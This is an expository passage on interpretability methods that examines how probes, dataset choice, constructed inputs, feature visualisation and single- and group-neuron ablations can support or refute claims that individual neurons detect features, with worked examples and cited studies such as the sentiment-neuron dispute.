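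The objection is right about chance, but nobody needs to claim that the features are unrelated to neurons. The features in that study are directions in the residual stream, the running total to which every earlier layer adds its output, so we would expect them to be related to the neurons that produce it. The claim under test was that each feature is the same thing as a single neuron. A correlation of 0.3 means that a linear prediction from the neuron accounts for 0.3², or 9 per cent, of the variation in the feature. This is far too little for the two to be identical, although it is far more than we would see if they were unrelated. The test is inconclusive for the 18 per cent of features with correlations above 0.3, since some of them may well correspond to a single neuron.

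### Neurons that a probe ignores

Instead of examining neurons one by one, a researcher can train a small model, called a probing classifier or probe, to predict the feature from many activations at once. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds everything up and predicts that the feature is present if

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_na_n + b > 0.

A sparse probe gives nonzero weight to at most k neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used such probes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) to look for neurons that correspond to particular features in language models. If a probe with k = 1 does nearly as well as a probe with k = 50, a single neuron tracks the feature closely. If accuracy climbs steadily with k, no single neuron predicts the feature nearly as well as the group does.

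A neuron can carry a feature even if a probe gives it a weight of zero. Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 are duplicates and both fire exactly when Arabic script is present. A probe can put all its weight on neuron 1, all of it on neuron 2, or half on each, and its predictions will be identical. A sparse probe with k = 1 can use only one of them, and which one it uses may depend only on the random start of its training. The other neuron gets a weight of zero even though it detects Arabic script perfectly.

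A large weight can mislead as well. Let neuron 1 compute the feature plus some disturbance, for instance the length of the sentence, and let neuron 2 compute only the disturbance:

a₁ = feature + length, a₂ = length.

The best probe subtracts neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's, with weights 1 and −1. The weights are equal in size, even though neuron 2 carries no information about the feature if sentence length is unrelated to the feature. So the weights in a joint probe show how the probe solved its task, but not whether a single neuron represents the feature. Testing neuron 2 requires a probe trained on that neuron alone. To test whether a feature depends on the one neuron that a sparse probe found, one can exclude that neuron, retrain the probe and see whether another neuron takes its place.

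A linear probe on a single neuron can fail even when the neuron's activation identifies the feature. No linear probe could pick out Arabic from the neuron that reached 10 on Korean, 6 on Arabic and 0 on English, because no single threshold separates 6 from both 0 and 10. Yet the neuron's activation identifies Arabic perfectly, as a histogram of the activations for each language would show.

Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a phrase fitted a GPT-4 description, using either neurons with matching descriptions or random neurons from a layer. The F1 score was 0.60 with a single matching neuron and 0.29 with a single random one. With 16 neurons, it was 0.73 for matching neurons and 0.69 for random ones. A probe on 16 random neurons thus scored higher than a probe on the one neuron that supposedly represents the concept, which is evidence against a dedicated neuron for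 the typical concept in the sample. The result also shows that a probe's success with a group of neurons is no sign that the group has any special role.

### One neuron in several datasets

The rates in these tests depend on the collection of inputs as well as the neuron. The margins of error above assume that the inputs are a random sample of the population of interest, so they don't account for errors from leaving out part of that population. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that seems to represent clouded lungs but in fact responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If all the test images of clouded lungs come from that hospital, testing ten times as many would make the wrong label look more certain.

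*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that the sentences that activate a neuron most can be misleading in practice. The study used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and found the top sentences for individual neurons separately in several collections of text. Within one collection, a neuron's top sentences often shared a simple pattern, so an observer would have named the neuron with confidence. In another collection, the same neuron's top sentences shared a different pattern, or none. The effect also appeared for directions that combine many neurons. The paper attributes it partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrowness of ordinary text collections, each of which covers a small slice of possible English sentences. If a collection consists of questions from a website, for example, a neuron's top sentences may resemble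 each other because the whole collection does.

Denials depend on the dataset too, some more than others. If someone claims that a neuron fires only for Arabic script, strong firing on Korean text refutes the claim, wherever the text came from. But claims about rates depend on which texts the dataset includes. For example, neuron 489 in Anthropic's small model responds to a mix of non-English languages. In a dataset of only English and Arabic, it might well look like an Arabic detector, with high precision and no obvious false alarms. Adding some Russian and Korean text would be enough to show that it isn't one.

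## Tests with constructed inputs

Russian and Korean text is easy to find, so adding some to a dataset can show that neuron 489 is not an Arabic detector. Other tests need inputs that barely exist, so researchers have to draw, edit or generate them. For example, an image of a snout without the rest of the head would help show whether a neuron such as 4b:409 responds to the snout or to the rest of the head.

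### Separating a feature from its companion

Suppose that a neuron's average activation is

a = αH + βS + c,

where S is 1 if a snout is visible and 0 if not, and H is the same for the rest of the head. If H and S are equal in every photograph, the formula reduces to (α + β)H + c. The photographs then fix the sum α + β, but a neuron that ignores the snout (β = 0) and a neuron that ignores everything else (α = 0) fit them equally well. A million more photographs of the same kind would only measure the sum more precisely. Measuring α and β separately requires at least one of the two combinations that ordinary photographs leave out:

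| | Snout visible | Snout hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest of head visible** | ordinary photograph of a dog's face | face with the snout covered |
| **Rest of head missing** | snout pasted onto a plain background | plain background |

If the neuron fires as strongly for the pasted snout as for the whole face, and does not fire when the snout is covered, it detects snouts and the dog-head claim is false. If it fires when the snout is covered but not for the snout alone, the snout claim is false. A neuron that fires only for the complete face detects the combination of parts. Covering any part of a picture may change the activation, so a fair test also covers an area of the same size elsewhere.

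One picture for each cell is not enough. The toy neuron from the first section fires for a snout alone if the snout is sharp enough. But pictures made from one ordinary face would suggest that it needs both snout and eyes, because it fires for the whole face and not for that face's snout alone. Varying the strength of each feature, or recording the pre-activation, would show that it does not need both.

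The same design works for text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined dictionary features that were more active on passages of reasoning than on other text. They took a few of the words that activated each feature most and inserted them into ordinary web text, so that the cue words appeared without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the features, although the count includes rises as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. For a sample of the features that didn't respond to inserted words, they had a language model write text without reasoning that might activate the feature, and paraphrase reasoning passages so that they might not. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature above half of its maximum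 on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features in this second test met the criteria for a reasoning feature. This refutes the claim that these features follow reasoning reliably, but it doesn't measure how often they fail on ordinary text, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples.

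Image generators make such tests easy to run on vision networks. The photographs that most activate neuron 162 of ResNet-18, an image classifier, suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* reports that the neuron activated on 98 per cent of images generated from the second label, but on only 26 per cent of those from the first. This is good evidence that a beard is not enough to activate the neuron, but it doesn't show that a curly coat is, because images generated from the second label may well show dogs with beards.

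Editing an existing picture gives more control over what else is in it. In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) used this method on the human brain, where researchers usually locate the region for a concept by looking for the strongest response. They generated pictures of 260 concepts, then used an image editor to remove the concept from some of them without changing the rest of the picture. Over 70 per cent of the regions chosen by strength of response did not respond specifically to their concept. Most of these responses were predicted by a model of the brain, not measured. The standard was also strict, because the researchers compared each original with the edited version that produced the strongest response, so one badly edited picture could count against a region. Even so, the result suggests that a strong response is a poor guide to what a region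 represents.

### Drawn curves and neuron 3b:379

Researchers studying the ten curve neurons of InceptionV1 tested one of them, 3b:379, with both photographs and drawings. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so it might be a clock detector. Without seeing the activations, one researcher labelled over 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way or unrelated images. Strong activations almost always came from images with curves. Weak activations were far more common, and many came from images in which he saw no curve.

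How much the weak activations matter depends on whether one counts firings or adds up activation. Suppose a neuron fires 100 times, 10 times on curves with an activation of 10 and 90 times on other things with an activation of 1. Curves account for 10 per cent of its firings but 100 of the 190 units of total activation, or 53 per cent. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent by this second measure, the share of expected activation.

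The researchers attributed the other 45 per cent to labelling errors and noisy images. When they traced some of the firings back to the previous layer, they found faint curves in many images that the labeller had called unrelated. This explanation is plausible, but using the neuron's own inputs to judge whether a picture contains a curve is risky, because almost any false alarm could then be counted as a hit. The photographs also leave the neuron's sensitivity uncertain. After the researchers adjusted for how common each level of activation is, they found that the neuron fired weakly or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves. They attributed this to labelling errors as well, and to the rarity of curves, and did not report a hit rate.

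Drawings avoid the labelling problem because whoever draws a curve knows its orientation and radius. The drawn curves raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. They have no dial or hands, so the neuron is not a clock detector. Changing the curves' colour or filling them in made little difference, which also rules out interpretations that depend on a particular colour.

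A more serious rival explanation is that the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation, since it responds to curves with a wide range of radii and a little to straight edges. To test this, the researchers drew angles, each made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when either line matched the direction of part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. When the researchers rounded the angles step by step, the strongest response rose with each step. This refutes the claim that orientation alone explains the response. A weaker version of the claim remains possible, because edges at the right orientation do contribute and the researchers couldn't draw every possible shape.

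The drawings are also evidence against a strict version of the curve claim. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. A neuron that responds so differently to nearly identical curves is not a robust curve detector, even if it responds much more strongly to curves on average. Because of this sensitivity, a neuron that does not fire for one drawn curve may still fire for a nearly identical one, so a convincing denial needs many drawings with slightly different shapes.

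### How feature visualisation works

A researcher who draws curves has already guessed what the neuron responds to. Feature visualisation doesn't need a guess, because it builds the image from the neuron's activation:

1. Start from an image x, usually random noise, and keep the network's weights fixed.
2. Run the network on x and read the neuron's activation a(x).
3. Compute the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives, for each pixel, how much a tiny increase in its value would raise the activation.
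4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and go back to step 2.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update in step 4 as

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. The process stops after a fixed number of steps. It usually reaches only a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, so another starting image may lead somewhere else.

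We can apply the procedure to the toy neuron by adjusting its three inputs directly instead of pixels. The gradient of the pre-activation is then always 2.0 for snouts, 1.5 for eyes and −1.0 for wheels. With η = 0.1, each step adds 0.20 to the snout input and 0.15 to the eye input, and subtracts 0.10 from the wheel input. The final image has a sharp snout, clear eyes and no wheels.

On real networks, the procedure tends to produce noise-like patterns unless researchers restrict it, for example by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that such hand-designed restrictions may introduce a bias from outside the network. A penalty on fine detail, for instance, may keep fur out of the image even though fur activates the neuron.

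If the optimised image for a neuron does not show feature X, this is evidence that X is not what activates the neuron most. But X may still activate it less strongly, just as the neuron that reached 10 on Korean still reached 6 on Arabic. The procedure may also have stopped at a local maximum, or a restriction may have kept X out of the image. Repeating the procedure from many starting points, with a term that rewards differences between the images, reduces the risk of missing X because of a local maximum. The group that studied curve neurons did this and got curves every time, which is strong evidence against a second, equally strong stimulus. They conceded that the method could still miss a weaker one.

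### How far people can trust the images

Someone also has to interpret the image. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether these images help people predict what a unit responds to. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

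| Reference images | Correct answers, online participants |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67 per cent |
| Photographs that activate the unit most | 67 per cent |
| None | 60 per cent |

Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible scored 63 per cent. The optimised images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even though they are supposed to separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. Two of the researchers took the test and scored 69 per cent with optimised images and 73 per cent with photographs, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the result. The test used square patches of a single size on a small sample of units, and results varied a lot between units. The findings are still a reason to distrust a denial of the form "I can't see a dog's head in this image", because the viewer may have missed it.

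Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that an optimised image need not reflect how a unit responds to photographs. They altered InceptionV1 so that the units of its last layer responded to photographs almost exactly as before, but optimisation produced images unrelated to those responses. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, they made optimisation produce nearly the same image for all 512 units of a layer without changing the network's accuracy. Someone who controls a network could use such changes to mislead an auditor.

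Ordinary training has no such aim, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unaltered InceptionV1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known category, such as cats. If the optimised image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled this similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

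A score near 0 means that the optimised image of a cat has no more in common with photographs of cats than an image of a pizza does. Missing background can hardly explain so low a score. It could explain a score below 1, because photographs of cats often share sofas and carpets, which an image that successfully isolated the cat would lack. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. For the same reason, an optimised image on its own is weak grounds for rejecting a hypothesis.

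Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no refinement of the method can remove the problem entirely. Suppose we know which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If we guess the midpoint for every other image, our error is at most half the range, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error without more knowledge of the neuron. For example, two neurons might both have their maximum of 10 on the same picture of a dog's head and their minimum of 0 on the same blank picture, while one fires at 10 for all other dog heads and the other at 0. Their optimised images would be identical, but only one detects dog heads. The proof covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how often trained neurons differ in this way.

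### Neurons that signal a feature by falling silent

Maximisation also misses features that lower a neuron's activation. In the first section, the toy neuron fired at 0.9 for a dog's face with a wheel input of 0.1. If we raise the wheel input to 0.9, the neuron's activation drops to 0.1. An image built to maximise this neuron's activation would contain no wheels, but the same would be true for a neuron that ignores wheels.

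Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. They propose running feature visualisation in reverse to find inputs that minimise the neuron's pre-activation. Minimising the activation would not work for a ReLU neuron, because its activation is zero both for inputs that suppress it and for inputs that merely fail to excite it.

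To test whether real networks contain such neurons, they took the 100 images that activated each unit most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. Averaged over the units of the last layer before the classifier, the activations were:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
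| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random patch controls for damage to the picture. In the first two networks it had little effect on the activation, while the least activating patch removed most of it. In the third, a vision transformer, the gap between the two patches was much smaller. Hesse and colleagues also tested labels of the form "not X", which an earlier method had derived from recorded activations. Pasting in X lowered the activation no more than a random patch did, so a neuron can be inactive wherever X appears without X being the cause.

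Encoded absence is a weak notion. The toy neuron encodes the absence of wheels in a picture of a dog's face, but it also stays silent on an empty lawn, so it can't be used to find pictures without wheels. Still, a critic who claims a neuron has nothing to do with X should add X to inputs that already make the neuron fire and check that the activation doesn't fall. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes tests in both directions for visual neurons in monkeys, with one set of images generated to raise a neuron's predicted response and another to lower it.

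### When artificial inputs mislead

A neuron may treat an artificial input differently from any natural one. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which optimises inputs to a model of brain responses, cautions that the resulting patterns go beyond anything in natural data and may exploit quirks of the model. For the fusiform face area, the image with the clearest face did not produce the highest activation. A strong response to an optimised pattern therefore doesn't refute a claim about how a neuron responds to photographs.

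A neuron's failure to respond to a constructed input can be equally misleading. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, compared photographs of scenes with generated images that were meant to contain the same objects. For neurons whose labels matched an object in the photograph, the photograph produced the higher activation in 66 per cent of pairs when the generator worked from a text description, and in 74 per cent when it also started from the photograph. They report figures above 90 per cent for pairs in which the photograph activated the neuron strongly, but choosing pairs this way favours the photograph. Some generated images may have lacked the object, but that is a less likely explanation when the generator started from the photograph and kept its layout, and the gap was larger in those pairs.

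A neuron may therefore fail to fire for a generated snout because of the generator, not the snout. A critic can guard against this by producing the images for all four cells of the table in the same way. If the neuron fires for a generated face with a snout and stops firing when the same generator removes the snout, a generally weak response to generated images can't explain the difference. If it fires for neither image, the test gives no reason to reject either reading.

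## Removing single neurons: what the experiments found

Recorded activations and constructed inputs show what makes a neuron fire. Testing whether the rest of the network uses that firing requires an intervention, usually ablation.

### From a null result to a denial

An ablation of a single neuron takes four steps:

1. Choose a task and a set of test inputs, run the intact network on them, and record its score, such as the share of pictures it classifies correctly.
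2. Fix the neuron's activation at a constant, most often zero, for every input.
3. Run the same inputs again. Earlier layers compute the same numbers as before, but later layers now work with the constant.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define this kind of intervention as a copy of the model in which a constant function replaces the one that computed the chosen variable. For the toy neuron of the first section, the rule "take the weighted sum and apply the ReLU" becomes "output 0". Since the models are otherwise identical, any change in the score is an effect of the neuron.

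Now suppose that the score doesn't change. A critic may argue that the neuron is therefore not the dog-head detector that people took it for. That argument needs all of the following premises:

- The neuron was active on the test inputs. Otherwise the ablation replaced zero with zero.
- The task depends on the feature. A network can tell ships from lorries without any information about dog heads.
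- The score is fine enough to register the loss.
- No other neuron supplied the same information.
- The constant really removed the neuron's information, and later layers did not make up for the loss, a problem called self-repair that the next section takes up.
- A neuron that represents dog heads has to make a difference to the output.

The last premise is Harding's Use criterion, which someone who thinks information is enough for representation would reject. The other premises are empirical, and any of them could be false.

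For example, suppose neurons 1 and 2 both have an activation of 1 when a dog head is present and 0 otherwise. The logit for "dog" is 2a₁ + 2a₂, and the logit for "cat" is always 1. On a picture of a dog, "dog" wins by 4 to 1. If we remove either neuron, "dog" still wins by 2 to 1. "Cat" wins, by 1 to 0, only if we remove both. Accuracy stays the same after either single ablation, so by the critic's argument neither neuron detects dog heads, even though both detect them perfectly. A finer score than accuracy would have shown the effect, because the logit for "dog" drops from 4 to 2 after each single ablation.

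### Selective units and important units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether the units that look most like detectors are also the ones a network relies on. They measured each unit's class selectivity with the CCMAS, which Gale and colleagues later criticised. They calculated it for the class that activates the unit most. A unit whose activation averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2), or 0.5. The index is 0 if all the class averages are equal and 1 if the unit is active for only one class.

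Morcos and colleagues tested a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer network for small pictures in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images increased. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer.

The experiments found little sign that networks rely most on their selective units. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had minimal impact. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others. The results were similar when the researchers replaced selectivity with mutual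 information, which also captures small amounts of information about many classes. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units, or on optimised images for single units, "may be misleading".

Selectivity increased with depth in these networks, while ablations did more damage in early layers. Those two trends alone would produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance when the layers were pooled. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found that most of the negative relationship came from early layers and that later layers showed none. But selectivity was still not a good predictor of importance when layers were analyzed separately, which was the main finding.

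These results are weaker evidence against claims about detectors than they may seem, because the index measures selectivity for classes and most of those claims are about features. A curve neuron fires for bananas, wheels and cups, so its class selectivity is low. If removing it does a lot of damage, it counts as an important unit with low selectivity, even though it may be an excellent curve detector. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results might not carry over.

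### What an average over 365 classes hides

Morcos and colleagues used one score for all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and also measured the loss of accuracy in each class. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The pictures that most activated unit 115 in its fifth convolutional layer showed beds. Removing the unit lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, which on its own would look like a null result.

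These numbers are compatible because every class had the same number of test images, 200, so the overall drop is simply the average of the class drops:

overall drop = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₃₆₅) / 365.

Youth hostels contribute 23/365, or 0.06 points, to the overall drop, and bedrooms contribute 15/365, or 0.04 points. The network correctly classified 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms, out of 73,000 test images. The overall drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 146 images, so two of the 365 classes account for roughly half of it. Because of rounding, the true net loss could be anywhere between about 73 and 219 images. Even if an ablation cut accuracy on one class from 100 per cent to zero and left the other classes unchanged, overall accuracy would drop by only 0.27 points, so a researcher who looks only at the average could miss the complete loss of a class.

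Removing other units had effects similar to removing the bed unit. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered the network's accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered its accuracy on fountains and hot springs. In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but for more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

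Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit exaggerates the damage. Suppose an ablation randomly turns right answers wrong on 5 per cent of all images and wrong answers right on another 5 per cent. The change in accuracy for a class of 200 images would then have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the worst of 365 classes would typically lose six or seven points by chance. This can't explain a drop of 23 or 50 points, but it makes a drop of 10 less impressive.

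Zhou and colleagues used a better control than this calculation. They rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new coordinate mixed many units. They then set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. Choosing the worst class exaggerates the damage from removing a random direction just as it does for a single unit, but removing single units still did more damage to the worst class. The units were therefore more specialised than arbitrary combinations of units.

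The study confirmed that class selectivity is a poor guide to the overall drop in accuracy. In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing highly selective units even reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units. But removing more selective units caused a larger drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class. Using only measures such as selectivity and the overlap between a unit's firing and labelled objects, Zhou and colleagues correctly predicted the worst-affected class for about 39 per cent of units, far better than chance with 365 classes. The class a unit responds to most strongly is therefore useful evidence about its role, but it can't replace ablation.

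Researchers who ablate neurons in language models now often report the damage separately for each kind of text. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing neurons specific to a culture made the model worse mainly at predicting text from that culture, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect. *CRANE* (2026) scores a set of neurons for a language by comparing the damage to performance in that language with the largest damage in any other. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that ablating neurons selective for Chinese or English hurt performance in the targeted language more than in the other in all 17 models it examined.

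That last study selected neurons by an estimate of how much they affect the loss, because a neuron can fire strongly for a language and still have little effect on the output. Its result therefore shows that each model has neurons that affect one language more than the other, but not that the neurons with the strongest response to Chinese are among them. All three studies removed many neurons at once, so they can't show whether any single neuron is necessary.

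### The sentiment neuron

The best-known dispute over a single neuron began with a language model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character of a review. Such a network reads text step by step and computes each unit's new value partly from the units' previous values. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using the units' final values after the network had read each review.

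The classifier relied on surprisingly few units. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, a threshold on just one of them classified 92.30 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred that this unit's value contains almost all the sentiment information the model retains, and OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) described the result similarly. When the researchers fixed the value at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews, the reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, respectively.

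In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, put the claim to the test on four collections of reviews. They trained one classifier on all the units, one on all except the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone:

| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
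| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and MR contain short film reviews, and CR contains product reviews. Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 points on three of the collections and raised it by 0.11 points on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest took the rise as a sign that the neuron can interfere with classification, but it amounts to about two sentences in a test set of nearly 2,000.

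They also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most outperformed the sentiment neuron. This is good evidence that plenty of information about sentiment exists outside that neuron, although the comparison is not very fair because it sets 100 units against one.

Radford and colleagues' figures never ruled out that other units carry the same information. Guessing gets half of the IMDB reviews right. In Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment, the full set of units scored 42.28 points above guessing, the sentiment neuron alone scored 41.46 points above it (98 per cent of the full gain), and the other 4,095 units scored 41.77 points above it (99 per cent). By this measure, the neuron holds "almost all" of the sentiment signal, and so do the other units, because the information is largely the same. A high score for one neuron shows that it is nearly sufficient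 for the task, but not that the information is found nowhere else.

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a new classifier after each deletion, whereas an ordinary ablation keeps the original one. If two units both track sentiment perfectly and the original classifier uses only one of them, setting that unit to zero reduces accuracy to chance, but a new classifier can use the other unit and recover completely. Ablation with a fixed classifier tests what that classifier depends on, while retraining tests whether the remaining units contain enough information to replace the missing one. Neither outcome would show that the deleted unit lacks information about sentiment.

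Deleting the neuron from the classifier's inputs also did not remove it from the language model. The neuron was still active while the model processed each review, and in a recurrent network it could influence all the other units at every later step. Some of the information that the new classifier found in those units may therefore have come from the sentiment neuron. Testing this would require holding the neuron at a constant value while the model processes each review, then training the classifier on the other units.

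Radford and colleagues' experiment with generated reviews tested a different claim, that the model's own predictions depend on the neuron's value. Donnelly and Roegiest's results don't contradict that experiment, because a classifier may not need the neuron even when the model uses it to choose the next character.

Another of Donnelly and Roegiest's experiments casts more doubt on the label "sentiment". They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, and accuracy with all 4,096 units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16 per cent. One word at the end hardly changes the overall verdict of most reviews, so the units' final values seem to depend too much on the last words the model read. Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as tracking local sentiment. The classifier used all the units, however, so the experiment did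 not test the sentiment neuron specifically. Running the same test on that neuron alone could show that it does not represent the sentiment of a whole review, which retraining without it could not show.

### Removing neurons in groups

If several neurons carry the same information, removing them together should do much more damage than removing any one. Zhou and colleagues tested this by repeatedly removing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given scene class. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

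Dropout, a common training technique, can encourage this kind of sharing. It sets a random selection of units to zero at each training step. With a dropout rate of one half, information held in a single unit is missing half the time, but information copied to five units is lost only about 3 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that when a network was trained with dropout, removing any one unit did much less damage to the class it harmed most. A null result for one unit may therefore reflect how the network was trained more than what the unit responds to.

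Recent studies of language models show that redundancy varies a lot. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined a group of six neurons labelled "an + vowel". The researchers first switched off nearly all other neurons of the same type in the group's six layers, then removed the group's members one at a time. Removing any one of them, even the one with the strongest individual effect, hardly changed the model's predictions. The average KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities shift from the original ones, stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. In another group, which handles copying from earlier text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

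A group of neurons may be necessary even though none of its members is. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case. Masking any one of a small set of critical neurons had minimal effect on a language model. Performance stayed near normal as the researchers masked more of them, then collapsed once the number passed a threshold. If we added up the effects of the single ablations, we would wrongly predict that the set hardly matters.

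Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared the units that linear probes pick out with the units that matter under ablation. They divided the units in each layer of AlexNet into 16 groups of equal size, based on how much more active the units were for a target class than for others and how active they were overall. For each group, they trained a probe on the units' activations. Separately, they set all the units in the group to zero and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of 1,000 answers.

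Probes did well on groups that were either much more or much less active for the target class. Removing the group that was both highly selective for the target and highly active overall did the most damage. For bookcases, removing that group in the third convolutional layer lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places. For juncos, a kind of bird, removing any one group in any layer lowered it by no more than 60. Removing the most selective and active group also did the most damage in VGG16, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, although other groups mattered more in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 than in AlexNet.

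Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes pick out many units with little effect on the network's performance. They are right to warn against equating what a probe can read with what the network uses, but the ablation was a weak test for units that are less active for the target class. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 on juncos and 5 on most other birds. The 0 identifies juncos, and later layers may well use it to rule out the other birds. Setting the unit to 0 on a picture of a junco changes nothing, because it is already at 0. Raising it to 5 would test whether the low activation matters.

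A milder version of the same problem affects units with low overall activity. Setting an activation of 0.2 to zero is a smaller change than setting an activation of 8 to zero, so we would expect it to do less damage even if later layers were equally sensitive to both units. The pattern Hayne and colleagues found reliably describes what zeroing does, but part of it reflects the size of the change they made.

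### Networks trained without selective units

All of these experiments remove units from a network that has already learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that this can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training. Their networks minimised

loss = classification error term − α × (mean class selectivity),

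with the mean taken first over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. The output layer was exempt, since its units have to be selective for the network to give an answer.

In an 18-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, setting α to −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped below its original level. In a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by only around 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25 per cent.

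A network might reduce the penalty by spreading its selectivity across units, so that no single unit prefers a class but some weighted sum of units does. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sum and found that its selectivity also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers. There it stayed about the same, even though single units had become less selective. In those layers, the network still seems to represent the class as a direction, even though no single neuron detects it.

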